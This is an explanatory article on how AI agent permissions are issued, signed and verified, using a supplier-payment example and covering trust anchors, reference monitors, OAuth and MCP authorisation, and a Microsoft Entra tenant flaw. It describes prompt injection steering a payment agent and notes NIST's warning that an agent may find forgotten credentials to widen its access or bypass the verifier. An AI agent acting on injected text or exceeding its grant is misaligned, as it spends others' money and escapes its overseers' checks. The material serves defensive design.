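# What AI agent permissions rest on: who issues grants, who holds the signing keys, and whether the machine running the check can be trusted

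## What an authority check takes for granted

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses steps towards a goal and ordinary software carries them out. The model produces only text. To act, it writes a tool call, a short structured message that names a function and its arguments, such as a payment function with an amount and an account number. The surrounding software then runs the function. Agents use tool calls to read mail, search databases, run code and move money.

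Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, survey recent work on controlling agents and attribute the difficulty to how people use them. A user states a goal, and the agent chooses specific operations as it gathers information. Different routes to the same goal can touch different data and have different effects, so permission for one route does not necessarily cover another. Zhou and Zhang therefore distinguish the tools an agent can invoke from the actions it may take with them. For example, connecting an agent to a payment service makes payments possible but does not determine which payments the agent may make.

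A grant is a statement, usually signed, that gives an agent permission to do certain things under stated limits. The issuer is the person, organisation or program that creates and signs the grant. The holder is the agent that receives and presents it, and the verifier is the program that checks it before an action goes ahead. Zhou and Zhang describe a grant as a delegation of part of a user's authority, within the limits of the organisation's policy. They use "approval" only for an explicit confirmation by a user or reviewer that permits a sensitive operation or widens the grant.

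### One payment, step by step

A company's finance department wants an agent to pay routine supplier invoices. On Monday the department signs a grant with four limits: at most 2,000 euros per invoice, approved suppliers only, 20 payments in all, valid until Friday. The company's payment service runs the verifier.

In practice such a grant is a small data file. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes one that identifies the agent, the authority that signs the grant, and the resource the issuer intends it for, and that sets limits such as a spending budget or a rule about passing on the permission. The grant in the invoice example also contains the agent's public key, so the payment service can tell the agent's requests from everybody else's.

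A digital signature is a number that a computer calculates from a document and a signing key. The issuer keeps the signing key secret and gives a matching verification key to anyone who needs it. With the verification key, a program can check whether a signature matches a document, but it cannot feasibly work out the signing key. According to *Digital Signatures*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a signature assures a reader that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. NIST's glossary entry *Claimed signatory* defines that party, from the verifier's side, as the entity that "purportedly" generated the signature. The calculation ties the document only to a key, so the verifier needs another way to establish who holds that key.

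On Wednesday the agent finds an invoice for 1,450 euros from a packaging supplier. It calls the payment tool, attaches the grant and signs the request with its own signing key. The payment service then works through these steps:

1. It reads the grant and finds the issuer's name, the agent's public key and the four limits.
2. It looks up the finance department's verification key in its own settings and tests the signature on the grant.
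3. It tests the signature on the request with the agent's public key from the grant.
4. It compares the payment with the limits. The amount is below 2,000 euros, the supplier is on the list, the agent has made six payments so far, and Friday has not passed.
5. It pays the invoice and raises the count to seven. Had any step failed, it would have refused.

### A valid signature and an authorised action

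Suppose the agent instead asks for 2,600 euros. The payment service must refuse, even though the grant is genuine and unaltered and its signature verifies. It must also refuse a 21st payment, or any payment on Saturday. The signature protects the wording of the limits, but the service needs facts outside the signed text to decide whether a particular payment falls within them, and most of those facts change after the issuer has signed.

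| Limit in the grant | What the payment service needs besides the signed text |
|---|---|
| At most 2,000 euros per invoice | The amount in the request |
| Approved suppliers only | The current list of approved suppliers |
| 20 payments | A reliable count of payments already made |
| Valid until Friday | A correct clock |
| This agent only | Proof that the request came from the agent's key |

Working designs divide the check in the same way. *AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a layer between an agent and its tools that issues a fresh signed token for each tool call it approves. The token has thirteen fields, including the agent, the action, the resource, the expiry time and the number of calls it covers. Any verifier can check the signature over these fields without contacting the issuer. Before the call runs, a gateway also checks expiry, revocation, the remaining budget,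 the identity of the agent presenting the token, and whether the request matches the token's action and resource. In the paper's sample banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call.

A payment can pass all these comparisons and still be one that nobody in the finance department wanted. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao give the case of a transaction record into which an attacker has written an instruction to transfer funds. This is prompt injection, in which text placed in material an agent reads steers the agent into acting for someone else. The agent then proposes a payment, which is the kind of action its grant covers. To catch this, AgentCap also tracks where the recipient's details came from and rejects a recipient who appears only in untrusted material. But the policy's author decides which sources count as trusted. AgentCap guarantees that a tool call goes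 through only if it satisfies the configured policy, and Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao write that their review tools cannot make up for a policy that permits too much. In any permission system, "authorised" means only that the action fits the rules as someone wrote them.

### Trust anchors

In step 2 the payment service looked up the finance department's key in its own settings. A key stored there is a trust anchor. *Trust Anchor Format* (Housley, Ashmore and Wallace, 2010), an internet standard, defines a trust anchor as an authoritative entity represented by a public key and associated data. The key is used to verify signatures, and the data limit the kinds of information or action for which the entity is authoritative. In the invoice example, the data might limit the finance department's key to supplier payments. The payment service would then reject a grant to change someone's salary signed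 with that key, even if the signature was valid.

The limits are easy to neglect. *Trust Anchor Management Requirements* (Reddy and Wallace, 2010) describes a key that an administrator installs so that programs can check timestamps. If several applications share the store that holds the key, one of them may also use it to accept certificates, which nobody intended. Housley and colleagues point out that a thief who has an anchor's signing key can pose as the anchor, but only within the limits that verifiers enforce. They add that relying on the wrong public key can do similar harm without any theft.

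A verifier needs its trust anchors before it can check anything, and it cannot derive them from the grants it receives. Reddy and Wallace write that anchors have "only local significance", meaning that someone configures each verifier with its own set. The finance department's key is an anchor for the payment service because an administrator put it there, and it may not be an anchor for the company's mail server. Anchors often arrive as self-signed certificates, which are files signed with the same key they describe. The signature doesn't prove that the contents are true, since anyone can create a key pair and sign the sentence "this key belongs to the finance department". Confidence in the key has to come from outside the system, typically from an administrator comparing its fingerprint, a short digest of the key, with one from an authoritative source. The verifier therefore assumes that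 its anchors are right, and all its later conclusions depend on that assumption.

### Why the agent's request counts as the department's

The payment service treats the agent's request as though the finance department had made it, even though no one in the department has seen the packaging invoice. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) gives a notation that makes the reasoning behind this explicit. Its principals can be people, departments, machines or keys. "A says s" means that one may proceed as though A had made the statement s. A key "says" a statement when a signature on it verifies under that key. "A ⇒ B", read "A speaks for B", means that whenever A says something, one may believe that B says it too.

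An authority check relies mostly on one rule. If principal A says that principal B speaks for A, then B does, and the announcement may also come from anyone who already speaks for A. Lampson and colleagues call this the handoff rule, and they justify it on the grounds that B could have asked A to make each statement, with the same effect, as long as A was competent and within reach.

In its plain form the relation covers everything the speaker says, which is far too much for an agent that pays invoices. Lampson and colleagues mention a weaker version that holds only for certain statements. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) carries the idea over to AI agents and distinguishes full delegation, in which the agent acts for a person without constraints, from delegation with conditions or a limited scope. The derivation for the packaging invoice uses the limited form:

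1. FinanceKey ⇒ Finance. This is the trust anchor.
2. FinanceKey says (AgentKey ⇒ Finance, for payments within the limits). This is the signed grant.
3. AgentKey ⇒ Finance, for payments within the limits. This follows from lines 1 and 2 by the handoff rule.
4. AgentKey says "pay this invoice", and the invoice is within the limits. This is the signed request, after the comparison in step 4 of the check.
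5. Finance says "pay this invoice". This follows from lines 3 and 4.

Lines 3 and 5 are logic. The rest enters from outside, and signatures support only part of it.

No signature supports line 1. A company could add one by having a certification authority (an office that vouches for keys) sign a certificate for FinanceKey. Line 1 would then follow from other statements, but these would include two new premises: that the authority's key speaks for the authority, and that the authority speaks for Finance. Lampson and colleagues openly accept premises of this kind and explain the risk. An authority that can vouch for the department's key can also vouch for a key it controls itself, and so can speak for the department whenever it likes. Verifiers can find issuers' keys in several ways, which differ in who gets this power, but each starts from some premise of this kind.

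Believing line 1, that a key speaks for the finance department, also requires believing that only the department can sign with it. Lampson and colleagues give informal reasons for such beliefs and leave the secrecy of keys out of the formal theory. They also handle time informally. Each premise has a lifetime, and a conclusion lasts only as long as its shortest-lived premise. Line 1 can be true on Monday, when the department signs, and false on Wednesday if someone steals the key in between.

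For line 2, the signature shows that the grant with these exact limits came from the holder of the signing key, but not that the limits express what the department wanted. Line 4 needs the amount, the supplier list, the payment count and the clock from the table above, and the payment service takes each of them from its own records or from the request. Some machine also has to run the whole derivation. Lampson and colleagues exclude each computer's hardware and local operating system from their analysis and assume that they work.

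### The program that does the checking

A correct derivation protects the company's money only if a program carries it out before every payment. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, gave the standard account of what that program must be like. The US Air Force had commissioned the study because it wanted users with different security clearances to share one computer. The threat that worried Anderson's panel was a malicious user with a legitimate account. The panel's answer was the reference monitor, the notion that a mechanism checks every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of what that user may do. The mechanism has to meet three requirements:

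- It must be tamper-proof, because a check that someone can alter protects nothing.
- The system must always invoke it. If some programs can run without the check, those programs become part of the security mechanism and must meet the other two requirements themselves.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody has grounds for believing that it works.

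Anderson applied the list to a commercial system, Honeywell's GCOS III. Most of that operating system ran with the hardware's memory check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. Even if the whole operating system counted as the checking mechanism, it and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse. Testers had also broken into it repeatedly. CSF Tools' *AC-25*, a copy of an entry in NIST's catalogue of security controls, still repeats the requirements nearly word for word.

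Work on agents has adopted the reference monitor because a language model cannot meet its requirements. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) argues that a model that follows its rules most of the time is not enough for security. It places the final decision in deterministic code outside the model and compares this with the reference monitor of the 1970s. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) sets out rules for checking high-risk AI actions and lists three conditions the rules cannot guarantee: every relevant action passes the check, nobody interferes with the verifier, and no other path to the action exists. These remain assumptions about each installation. In the invoice example, an agent that also has the password for the bank's website can bypass the payment service and pay anyone without presenting a grant.

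Anderson acknowledged that the concept assumes the system has identified its users correctly, the premises and communication lines are secure, and the hardware works. Lampson and colleagues define the trusted computing base as the small amount of software and hardware that security depends on, as distinct from a much larger amount that can misbehave without affecting security. Signatures help to keep it small. A verifier can fetch a signed grant from an untrusted disk over an untrusted network, because any change to the grant makes the signature check fail. The component that delivered the grant can at worst cause a refusal, which delays the supplier's payment. Lampson and colleagues call a system with this property "fail-secure".

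For the invoice example, the trusted computing base contains the verifier, the trust anchor, the supplier list, the payment count, the clock and the host, which is the computer and system software that run the check. The agent, its model and its mailbox can stay outside it. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) draws the same boundary. It requires that the agent be unable to modify the monitor that checks it, but allows the model, its memory, its tools and any subagents to be hostile. The design also requires that Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a), meaning that every effect an action a has when it runs in state S must be among the effects the monitor verified beforehand. Suppose an update to the payment tool makes it settle a supplier's old balance together with each new invoice. The account then loses 3,000 euros when the verifier approved only 1,450, even though every check worked as designed.

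### The five assumptions

An authority check depends on five assumptions. In most of the failures described below, the signature still verifies, so the payment log looks normal.

1. *Right issuer*: the key that the verifier accepts belongs to a party with the right to permit the action. If an administrator has installed the marketing department's key by mistake, marketing can sign grants that spend the finance department's money.
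2. *Exclusive key*: nobody but the issuer can sign with the issuer's key. If a thief copies it, the thief can write a new grant for 200,000 euros, payable to any account, and the payment service will honour it up to whatever limits its trust anchor sets.
3. *Current key*: the key is still valid at the moment of the check. If the finance department replaced its key on Tuesday after losing a laptop and the payment service has not heard, grants signed on the lost laptop still work on Wednesday.
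4. *Faithful grant*: the limits in the grant are the ones its issuer meant. If the grant lists suppliers by name and the department had their known bank accounts in mind, a forged invoice with an approved name and a thief's account number passes.
5. *Sound host*: the computer that runs the check does so correctly every time. If the payment count returns to zero whenever the machine restarts, the limit of 20 payments becomes 20 payments per restart.

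## Who is entitled to issue a grant

The right-issuer assumption has two parts. The verification key must belong to the party that the grant names as its issuer, and that party must have the right to permit the action. A verifier can get one part right and the other wrong. The wrongly installed marketing key, for example, did belong to marketing, but marketing had no right to permit the action.

### Five possible issuers

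An issuer can pass on only authority it already has. In the invoice example, five parties could each sign a grant for the agent: the clerk who uses it, the employer's identity provider, the owner of the payment service, the company that runs the agent platform, and the agent itself.

A clerk can grant an agent permission to do anything the clerk is allowed to do. If the company lets the clerk pay invoices up to 5,000 euros, the clerk can sign a grant for 2,000 but has no authority to sign one for 20,000. For a private bank account, the user is the obvious issuer, since the money is their own. But few people have signing keys, and many give the agent their password instead. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post, describes this as a common pattern that leaves gaps in accountability, because the agent can then impersonate the person. The user's interests can also differ from those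 of whoever owns the money. For example, a clerk whose brother sells packaging might issue a grant that favors him and that the company would not have signed.

An identity provider stores an organisation's staff accounts and confirms users' identities to other services. It signs on the employer's behalf, so it can grant access to the company's money, files and mailboxes, but it has no authority to grant access to an employee's private bank account or a supplier's systems. Employer and employee may disagree about how much an agent should see, for instance when the company connects one to everybody's mailbox. *MCP Server Authentication in 2026* (Raj, 2026) describes a "zero-touch" arrangement introduced in June 2026 for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between agents and outside tools. Under it, the employer's identity provider grants access to the tool servers that the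 company has approved. Employees no longer see a consent page for each tool, so they also lose the chance to refuse there.

The owner of a service controls what happens inside it and can refuse any request, but that control doesn't entitle the owner to spend customers' money. A payment service that wrote its own grants against customers' accounts would exceed its rights even if every check passed. The owner and the user also have different interests in how much permission is requested. Broad permissions are less work to build and support than narrow ones, and an owner with its own agent product may prefer to keep rival agents out.

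The agent platform is the company that hosts and runs the agent. It knows which program is running under which name, so it is well placed to confirm the agent's identity. It has no claim on a customer's money, so its signature on a payment grant counts only if the customer's finance department has authorised it to sign such grants. A platform that earns money from use has a reason to make connections easy and permissions broad. Because a platform serves many customers, a mistake in its issuing process can affect all of them.

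An agent has only the authority that others have given it. It can sign requests, as the invoice agent does, and in some designs it can pass part of its authority to another agent, but it cannot gain authority by signing a grant for itself. Under the handoff rule, only Finance, or someone who already speaks for Finance on that matter, can widen the agent's limits. The agent can do things the user does not want, with or without a prompt injection. NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited authorisation may find forgotten credentials and use them to widen its access.

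In most deployed systems, the party entitled to permit an action is not the one whose key signs the grant. OAuth, the standard behind most web pages that ask whether an app may connect to an account, separates the two. The user clicks "allow" on an authorisation server's page, and the server issues a token, which is the grant. The service that later checks the token has evidence only of what the server did. It has to assume that the server identified the right person, that this person agreed, and that they had the authority to permit the action. The right-issuer assumption includes all three, so an administrator who adds one server to a list of trusted issuers is assuming more than it may seem. How well the token reflects what the user intended falls under the faithful-grant assumption.

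### From an issuer's name to its key

A grant normally carries its issuer's name, and the verifier has to find the verification key for that name. In the invoice example, the payment service keeps the finance department's key in its own settings. This is called a pinned key. Pinning works for one department and one service, but a service with thousands of business customers needs a method that doesn't require an administrator to handle each key.

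The usual method is a list of keys that the issuer publishes on the web. Suppose the finance department's grants now come from the company's identity provider, whose name is a web address under the company's domain. The payment service proceeds as follows:

1. It compares the issuer's name in the grant with its own list of accepted issuers, and refuses the grant if the name is missing.
2. It combines the name with a standard path and downloads a short description file from the resulting address.
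3. It checks that the file gives the same issuer name that it started with.
4. It reads the location of the key list in the file and downloads the list.
5. It picks the key whose identifier matches the one in the grant, and tests the signature.

Step 1 is easy to leave out because the later steps work for any issuer. Anyone can register a domain and publish a well-formed key list, so without the list of accepted issuers, the other steps show only that the owner of some domain signed the grant.

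Steps 2 and 4 rely on the domain name system to find the right machine, and on a web certificate, in which a certification authority vouches that a key belongs to a domain. Verifiers usually accept certificates from dozens of authorities. If a company lets its domain lapse, a stranger can buy it and, without breaking into any system, publish a new key list at the old address. The payment service will then accept the stranger's grants.

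A registry is a directory that links names to keys. According to *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, the US National Security Agency recommends that developers give each agent its own keys or certificates, list them in a trusted registry, and deny access to anything not listed. The verifier needs the registry's own key or address in advance, and relies on the operator to check newcomers carefully and remove old entries. Enterprise Security Tech, reporting on guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, mentions "orphaned agents" that keep broad permissions after nobody is responsible for them. A registry entry also shows only whose key it is, not what that party may permit.

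A decentralised identifier (DID) is a name in a format that the World Wide Web Consortium standardised. Part of the name indicates a method for finding the verification key. With the "web" method, the verifier downloads a file from a domain, so this method relies on the same things as a published key list. With the "key" method, the name is an encoded form of the key itself, so the verifier has nothing to look up and nobody can attach a different key to the name. The administrator must still learn from another source that the name belongs to the finance department. Other methods read the key from a shared ledger and depend on whoever maintains it.

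| Method | What the verifier relies on | Who could supply a false key |
|---|---|---|
| Key list at a web address | Domain name, web certificates, the issuer's web server | Whoever takes over the domain or the web server, or obtains a false certificate |
| Registry | The operator's honesty and its checks on newcomers | The operator, or anyone who deceives it |
| DID, "web" method | The same as a key list | The same as for a key list |
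| DID, "key" method | The source from which the administrator learned the identifier | Whoever gave the administrator a wrong identifier |
| Pinned key | The administrator and the verifier's settings | Anyone who can change those settings |

Proposals for agents often combine these methods. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists ideas that companies sent to NIST, including an Agent Name Service from the domain registrar GoDaddy that ties agents' identities to domain names. Such a registry has the weaknesses of both the domain system and the registry's operator, but it lets a verifier check the agent of a company it has never dealt with, which a pinned key cannot do.

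### Tokens that carry their own key

Some token formats, including the signature format that most web tokens use, let the signer enclose the verification key in the token. A verifier that simply uses the enclosed key, instead of looking up the issuer's key, does not establish who signed the token.

Suppose a thief writes a grant for 200,000 euros and names the finance department as the issuer. The thief generates a new key pair, signs the grant with the signing key and encloses the matching verification key. The signature verifies because the enclosed key matches the one the thief signed with. The thief can also take a genuine grant, raise its limit, sign it again and swap the enclosed key. The check shows only that nobody has altered the file since it was last signed, not who signed it. A field that gives a web address for the key has the same defect, since the thief can fill in their own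 address.

An enclosed key is safe to use if the verifier connects it to something it already accepts, either by comparing it with a pinned copy or by following certificates from the key up to a trust anchor. The grant also contains the invoice agent's public key. That is safe because the finance department's signature covers it, and the payment service gets the department's key from elsewhere.

### The Model Context Protocol

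Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to call tools, such as a payment function. An MCP server offers the tools, and an MCP client in the agent's software calls them. The protocol's *Authorization* specification (revision of 28 July 2026) adapts OAuth to this setting. An authorisation server interacts with the user and issues access tokens, which the MCP server verifies. The authorisation server may run alongside the MCP server or belong to a separate organisation, and the specification does not define how it works internally.

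If the payment service offered its functions through MCP, the clerk's agent would connect like this:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The payment server refuses it and returns the location of a file about itself.
2. The client downloads the file, which names the authorisation server or servers that issue tokens for the payment server, and chooses one.
3. The client downloads the chosen authorisation server's own description and records the issuer name in it.
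4. The client identifies itself, preferably by a web address at which its maker publishes a description of it.
5. The client opens the authorisation server's page in the clerk's browser. The request names the payment server as the place where the client will use the token. The clerk approves.
6. The browser returns a one-time code, normally together with the issuer's name. The client compares this name with the one it recorded.
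7. The client exchanges the code for a token, and names the payment server again.
8. The client attaches the token to every request, and the payment server validates it each time.

Step 6 guards against a mix-up, in which a client deals with several authorisation servers and a dishonest one could try to obtain a code that an honest one issued. Before sending the code anywhere, the client must check that the issuer name in the response exactly matches the one it recorded, without normalising capital letters or trailing slashes. If the name is missing, the client must reject the response if the authorisation server has announced that it includes its name, and otherwise goes ahead. The specification only recommends that authorisation servers include the name, although its editors expect a later revision to require it. They also write that the comparison gives no protection if the client took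 the recorded name from an unvalidated source. This is the same regress as with trust anchors. The client can confirm that it is still dealing with the issuer it started with, but the payment server nominated that issuer in step 2.

Much therefore depends on the client reaching the right MCP server, because a fraudulent one can name its own authorisation server and show the clerk a convincing login page. The specification also requires the client to treat the permissions that a server lists when refusing a request as authoritative for that operation, so the server sets how much permission is needed and the user can accept or decline.

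Binding a token to one server limits how it can be misused. Suppose the company's agent also uses a translation server, and both servers accept tokens from the same authorisation server. Without binding, a dishonest translation server could present the agent's token to the payment server, where it would pass the issuer and signature checks. With binding, the token names the translation server as its audience, so the payment server must refuse it. *MCP Specs Update*, from Auth0, a company that sells login services, describes this benefit. An MCP server must also not pass on the tokens it receives, so the payment server cannot forward the agent's token to the bank behind it.

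These rules are a response to earlier failures. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) describes the July revision as a hardening pass after cases of audience confusion, in which a server accepted a token meant for another server, and of "confused deputies", programs that use their own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

According to Model Context Protocol (2026), the accompanying list of security considerations, binding a token to a server helps only where the authorisation server supports it. Clients must always name the intended server, but an authorisation server that ignores the name issues a token without an audience. A payment server that follows the rules must then reject that token, even from an honest agent. Operators under pressure to get things working may be tempted to drop the audience check. Binding also does not stop a thief from using a stolen token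 at the server it names, because these are bearer tokens.

Authorisation is optional in MCP. Its authorisation rules cover servers that a client reaches over the web. Under the specification, implementers should not use these rules for tool servers that run as local programs and exchange text directly with the client. Local servers instead get their credentials from their environment, typically from settings on the user's computer. MCP therefore has no issuer to check for these servers, and whether access was granted by someone entitled to grant it depends on who put the credentials there.

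MCP specifies how the parties find an issuer, identify it and restrict its tokens. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, notes that the trust relationships behind a deployment can span several systems and organisations. The owner of the payment service still has to decide whether the authorisation server has any right to permit payments from a given account.

### Two agent identity services

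Cloud providers now sell the issuing of agent identities as a service. Microsoft's version, Entra Agent ID, places agents in the same directory as an organisation's staff. An administrator or developer first creates a blueprint, a template for one kind of agent, and then makes agent identities from it. These identities have no credentials of their own. The software that runs the agents authenticates with the blueprint's credentials and asks Entra for a token in a particular agent's name, and Entra signs the token. A company can therefore give its invoice agent and its travel agent different permissions and see in the log which of them acted. But whoever controls the blueprint's credentials can obtain tokens for every agent made from it, so the separation between two agents with the same blueprint depends on the software that runs them.

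In Amazon's AgentCore Identity, an administrator enters the address of the company's identity provider, and the service checks callers' tokens against the keys published there. It then issues another token that ties the agent to the user it is working for, which the agent needs to fetch stored passwords and access tokens for outside services. The calling application can get this token by supplying either the user's own signed token, which the service verifies, or a user identifier in plain text, which it does not. With a plain-text identifier, the application itself vouches for the user's identity, and any application with permission to make the call can name any user. If the wrong identifier were supplied for the invoice agent, one employee's request could draw on another employee's access.

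### A service that did not check the tenant

A large identity provider issues tokens for thousands of organisations. Its signature shows that it issued a token, but the verifier must also check which organisation the token belongs to. The Microsoft Entra ID flaw catalogued as CVE-2025-55241 arose because a service left out this check.

Entra ID is the identity provider for Microsoft 365 and the Azure cloud. Each customer organisation has a tenant, a separate directory of its users, applications and permissions. Microsoft's services used undocumented credentials among themselves, called Actor tokens, which let one service act in a user's name. The Azure AD Graph API, an older interface for reading and changing directories, accepted these tokens. According to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Patches Severe Entra ID Tenant Takeover Bug*, the interface did not check that a token came from the tenant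 it was used to access.

In the invoice example, suppose the payment service has 500 client firms that all use one identity provider. The service confirms that the provider issued a grant, then pays from whichever account the request names, without checking that the firm in the grant owns that account. A bakery's agent can therefore spend a shipyard's money, even though the grant is real and the provider has done nothing wrong. The service is missing a check that limits each grant to the firm it was issued for, and every trust anchor should have a limit of this kind.

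Dirk-jan Mollema, the security researcher who discovered the flaw, writes in *One Token to rule them all* that an attacker could have made any change in a tenant that its Global Admins, the administrators with the highest rights, can make. The attacker could have taken over existing identities, created new ones and granted them any permission, and could also have gained access to Microsoft 365 and Azure. SecurityWeek reports that the flaw could have exposed every tenant in the world, except possibly those in national clouds, and that an intruder would have left no trace. Actor tokens also bypassed Conditional Access, which customers use to set their own sign-in rules.

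For a company that runs agents, the power to create identities is the worst of these. An intruder could have added an agent to the company's directory and given it permission to pay suppliers. The tokens that Entra later issued to this agent would have been genuine, signed with the right key, issued for the right tenant and backed by a permission on file. A payment service that made every check in this section correctly would have accepted them. A flaw at the issuer therefore affects every verifier that relies on it, and none of them can detect it from the tokens.

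According to Cloud Security Alliance's *Microsoft Entra ID Vulnerability*, Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July 2025 and Microsoft had a patch in place by 17 July. The page lists Microsoft's severity score of 10.0, the maximum, and a score of 9.0 from another assessment. Microsoft later stopped applications from requesting Actor tokens for the old interface. When it published the catalogue entry on 4 September, it told customers that they did not need to do anything. They could not have done anything beforehand either, because the check ran on Microsoft's side. An organisation that relies on a provider to issue grants benefits from the provider's engineers and fast repairs, but is also exposed to any flaws the provider misses.

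### What NIST asks and recommends

NIST has been working on agent identity through its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) opened the project in February with questions for industry. Several concern the issuer, including what information an agent's identity needs, whether the identity should be permanent or exist only for one task, and whether organisations should tie it to specific hardware, software or organisational boundaries. They also include how an agent proves its authority to perform a specific action, and how a system can bind the agent's identity to that of the human who authorised it.

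Booth and colleagues proposed building on existing standards, including OAuth, MCP, SPIFFE, which issues cryptographic identities to running programs, and SCIM, which is used to create and remove accounts across systems. They restricted the first phase to agents inside an enterprise, where the organisation controls both the agents and the systems they use, and left out external agents from untrusted sources. This makes the project manageable but postpones the hardest case, in which the verifier and the issuer have no prior relationship.

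Ryan Galluzzo of NIST told a conference that the NCCoE had received about 650 replies by email, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026). NIST has since published a summary of the comments. Respondents disagreed over whether to adapt existing standards or replace them, and Galluzzo said more of them favoured adapting. SpruceID, which makes digital credential software, asked NIST to test OAuth against designs in which the agent carries its permissions as signed credentials. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* summarises comments from two industry coalitions, which said that websites' existing bot defences are designed to block automated visitors and cannot recognise an agent that a customer has authorised.

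NIST's own view, set out in the August post, is that organisations should treat agents as entities with their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, and bind these to the user or system that operates the agent. For enterprises, NIST considers OAuth and SPIFFE adequate for many uses today. Consumers are a greater challenge, because a shop or bank has little control over the identity of a customer's agent and may be unable to tell it from the customer, particularly if the customer has shared a password. The FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, is in the early stages of looking at ways to issue agents with authenticators bound to users' identities. NIST expects people to keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy.

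Binding every agent to a person has a cost that these recommendations do not settle. After a November meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, Flanagan (2026) asked in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* why anyone wants to identify agents and what that means for the people they act for. In the invoice example, the packaging supplier needs to know that the payment is good, and the payment service needs to know that the finance department permitted it. Neither necessarily needs the clerk's name, but the company does, in case a payment turns out to be wrong.

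In October NIST published ten design principles, covering both consumer and enterprise use, in Booth et al.'s *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026), every agent should have an accountable identity, distinct from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. Systems should separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try, and keep a record of its actions that the agent cannot alter. The principles are meant to work together, because a confused deputy can have a valid identity, and stopping it still takes narrow permissions and a separate access decision. NIST acknowledges that current standards and products do not meet all ten, and plans a practice guide with working examples from its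 laboratory.

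## How authority passes from one agent to another

Companies often divide a job among several agents. In the invoice example, the accounts agent that holds Monday's grant might match the invoices with orders, then start a smaller program, a payment sub-agent, to make each payment. The sub-agent needs permission too. If the accounts agent signs a grant for it, the payment service receives a grant from an issuer that no administrator has entered in the service's settings, and it must check whether that issuer had the right to sign.

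### A chain with three links

The usual rule for passing on a grant is attenuation, which means passing it on with the same limits or tighter ones, never looser. The chain for Wednesday's packaging invoice then consists of three signed statements:

| Link | Signer | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Finance system | The accounts agent's public key; at most 2,000 euros per invoice, approved suppliers only, 20 payments, valid until Friday; the holder may pass it on once |
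| Sub-grant | Accounts agent | The sub-agent's public key; at most 1,500 euros, the packaging supplier only, one payment, valid until Wednesday evening |
| Request | Payment sub-agent | Pay the packaging supplier 1,450 euros |

The payment service checks the chain from its leaf, the request, back to its root, the finance system's grant:

1. It tests the signature on the request with the sub-agent's public key, which it reads from the sub-grant.
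2. It tests the signature on the sub-grant with the accounts agent's public key, which it reads from the grant.
3. It tests the signature on the grant with the finance system's key, which it takes from its own settings.
4. It checks that every limit in the sub-grant is at least as tight as the matching limit in the grant, and that the grant allowed the accounts agent to pass it on.
5. It compares the payment with the limits, then pays.

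Steps 1 and 2 use keys contained in the chain, so they prove nothing until step 3 connects the chain to a trust anchor. Under the handoff rule of Lampson and colleagues, the payment service can then accept the accounts agent as an issuer, but only for payments the agent could have made itself. The rule doesn't cover whether the department wanted the agent to pass its authority on. The department may have chosen this agent because its staff had tested it, so the grant in the table limits how often the holder may pass it on.

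Some verifiers skip the comparison in step 4 and only check that the payment satisfies every limit in the chain. A sub-grant for 5,000 euros is then harmless, because the 2,000-euro limit in the grant above it still applies.

A limit on total payments is harder to pass on than a limit on a single payment. Suppose the accounts agent starts five sub-agents and gives each a sub-grant for 20 payments. None of the sub-grants is looser than the grant, but together they permit 100 payments. To prevent this, the payment service has to count all the payments against the finance system's grant, not separately against each sub-grant.

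### An issuer that makes every token

Many companies would not let the accounts agent sign anything. Instead, one issuer makes every token, and an agent that wants to pass on authority asks it for a new one. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define such a request as an extension of OAuth. In the invoice example it could work like this:

1. The accounts agent sends its own token to the authorisation server, along with a token that identifies the payment sub-agent. It names the payment service and the permission it wants.
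2. The authorisation server validates both tokens and applies its own policy.
3. The server returns a new token for the sub-agent. In one of the standard's examples, the new token lasts one minute.
4. The sub-agent presents the new token to the payment service, which tests the authorisation server's signature.

The payment service verifies one signature from a known issuer, and the company can set its rules and keep its log in one place. But the payment service depends entirely on the server's policy to decide whether a new token is narrower than the old one, because the standard leaves the contents of tokens and the trust model to each deployment. If a mistake in that policy turned a 2,000-euro token into a 20,000-euro one, the payment service would not detect it, because it never sees the old token.

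The new token may identify only the person for whom the sub-agent is acting, in which case the payment service cannot tell the two apart. Jones and colleagues call this impersonation. Under what they call delegation, the token also names the sub-agent. It can list earlier programs too, nested inside one another, so the payment service could see that the accounts agent came before the sub-agent. But the standard forbids verifiers to use this list of earlier programs when they decide on access. The authorisation server writes the list and the accounts agent does not sign it, so an auditor who doubts an entry cannot check it against the accounts agent's key.

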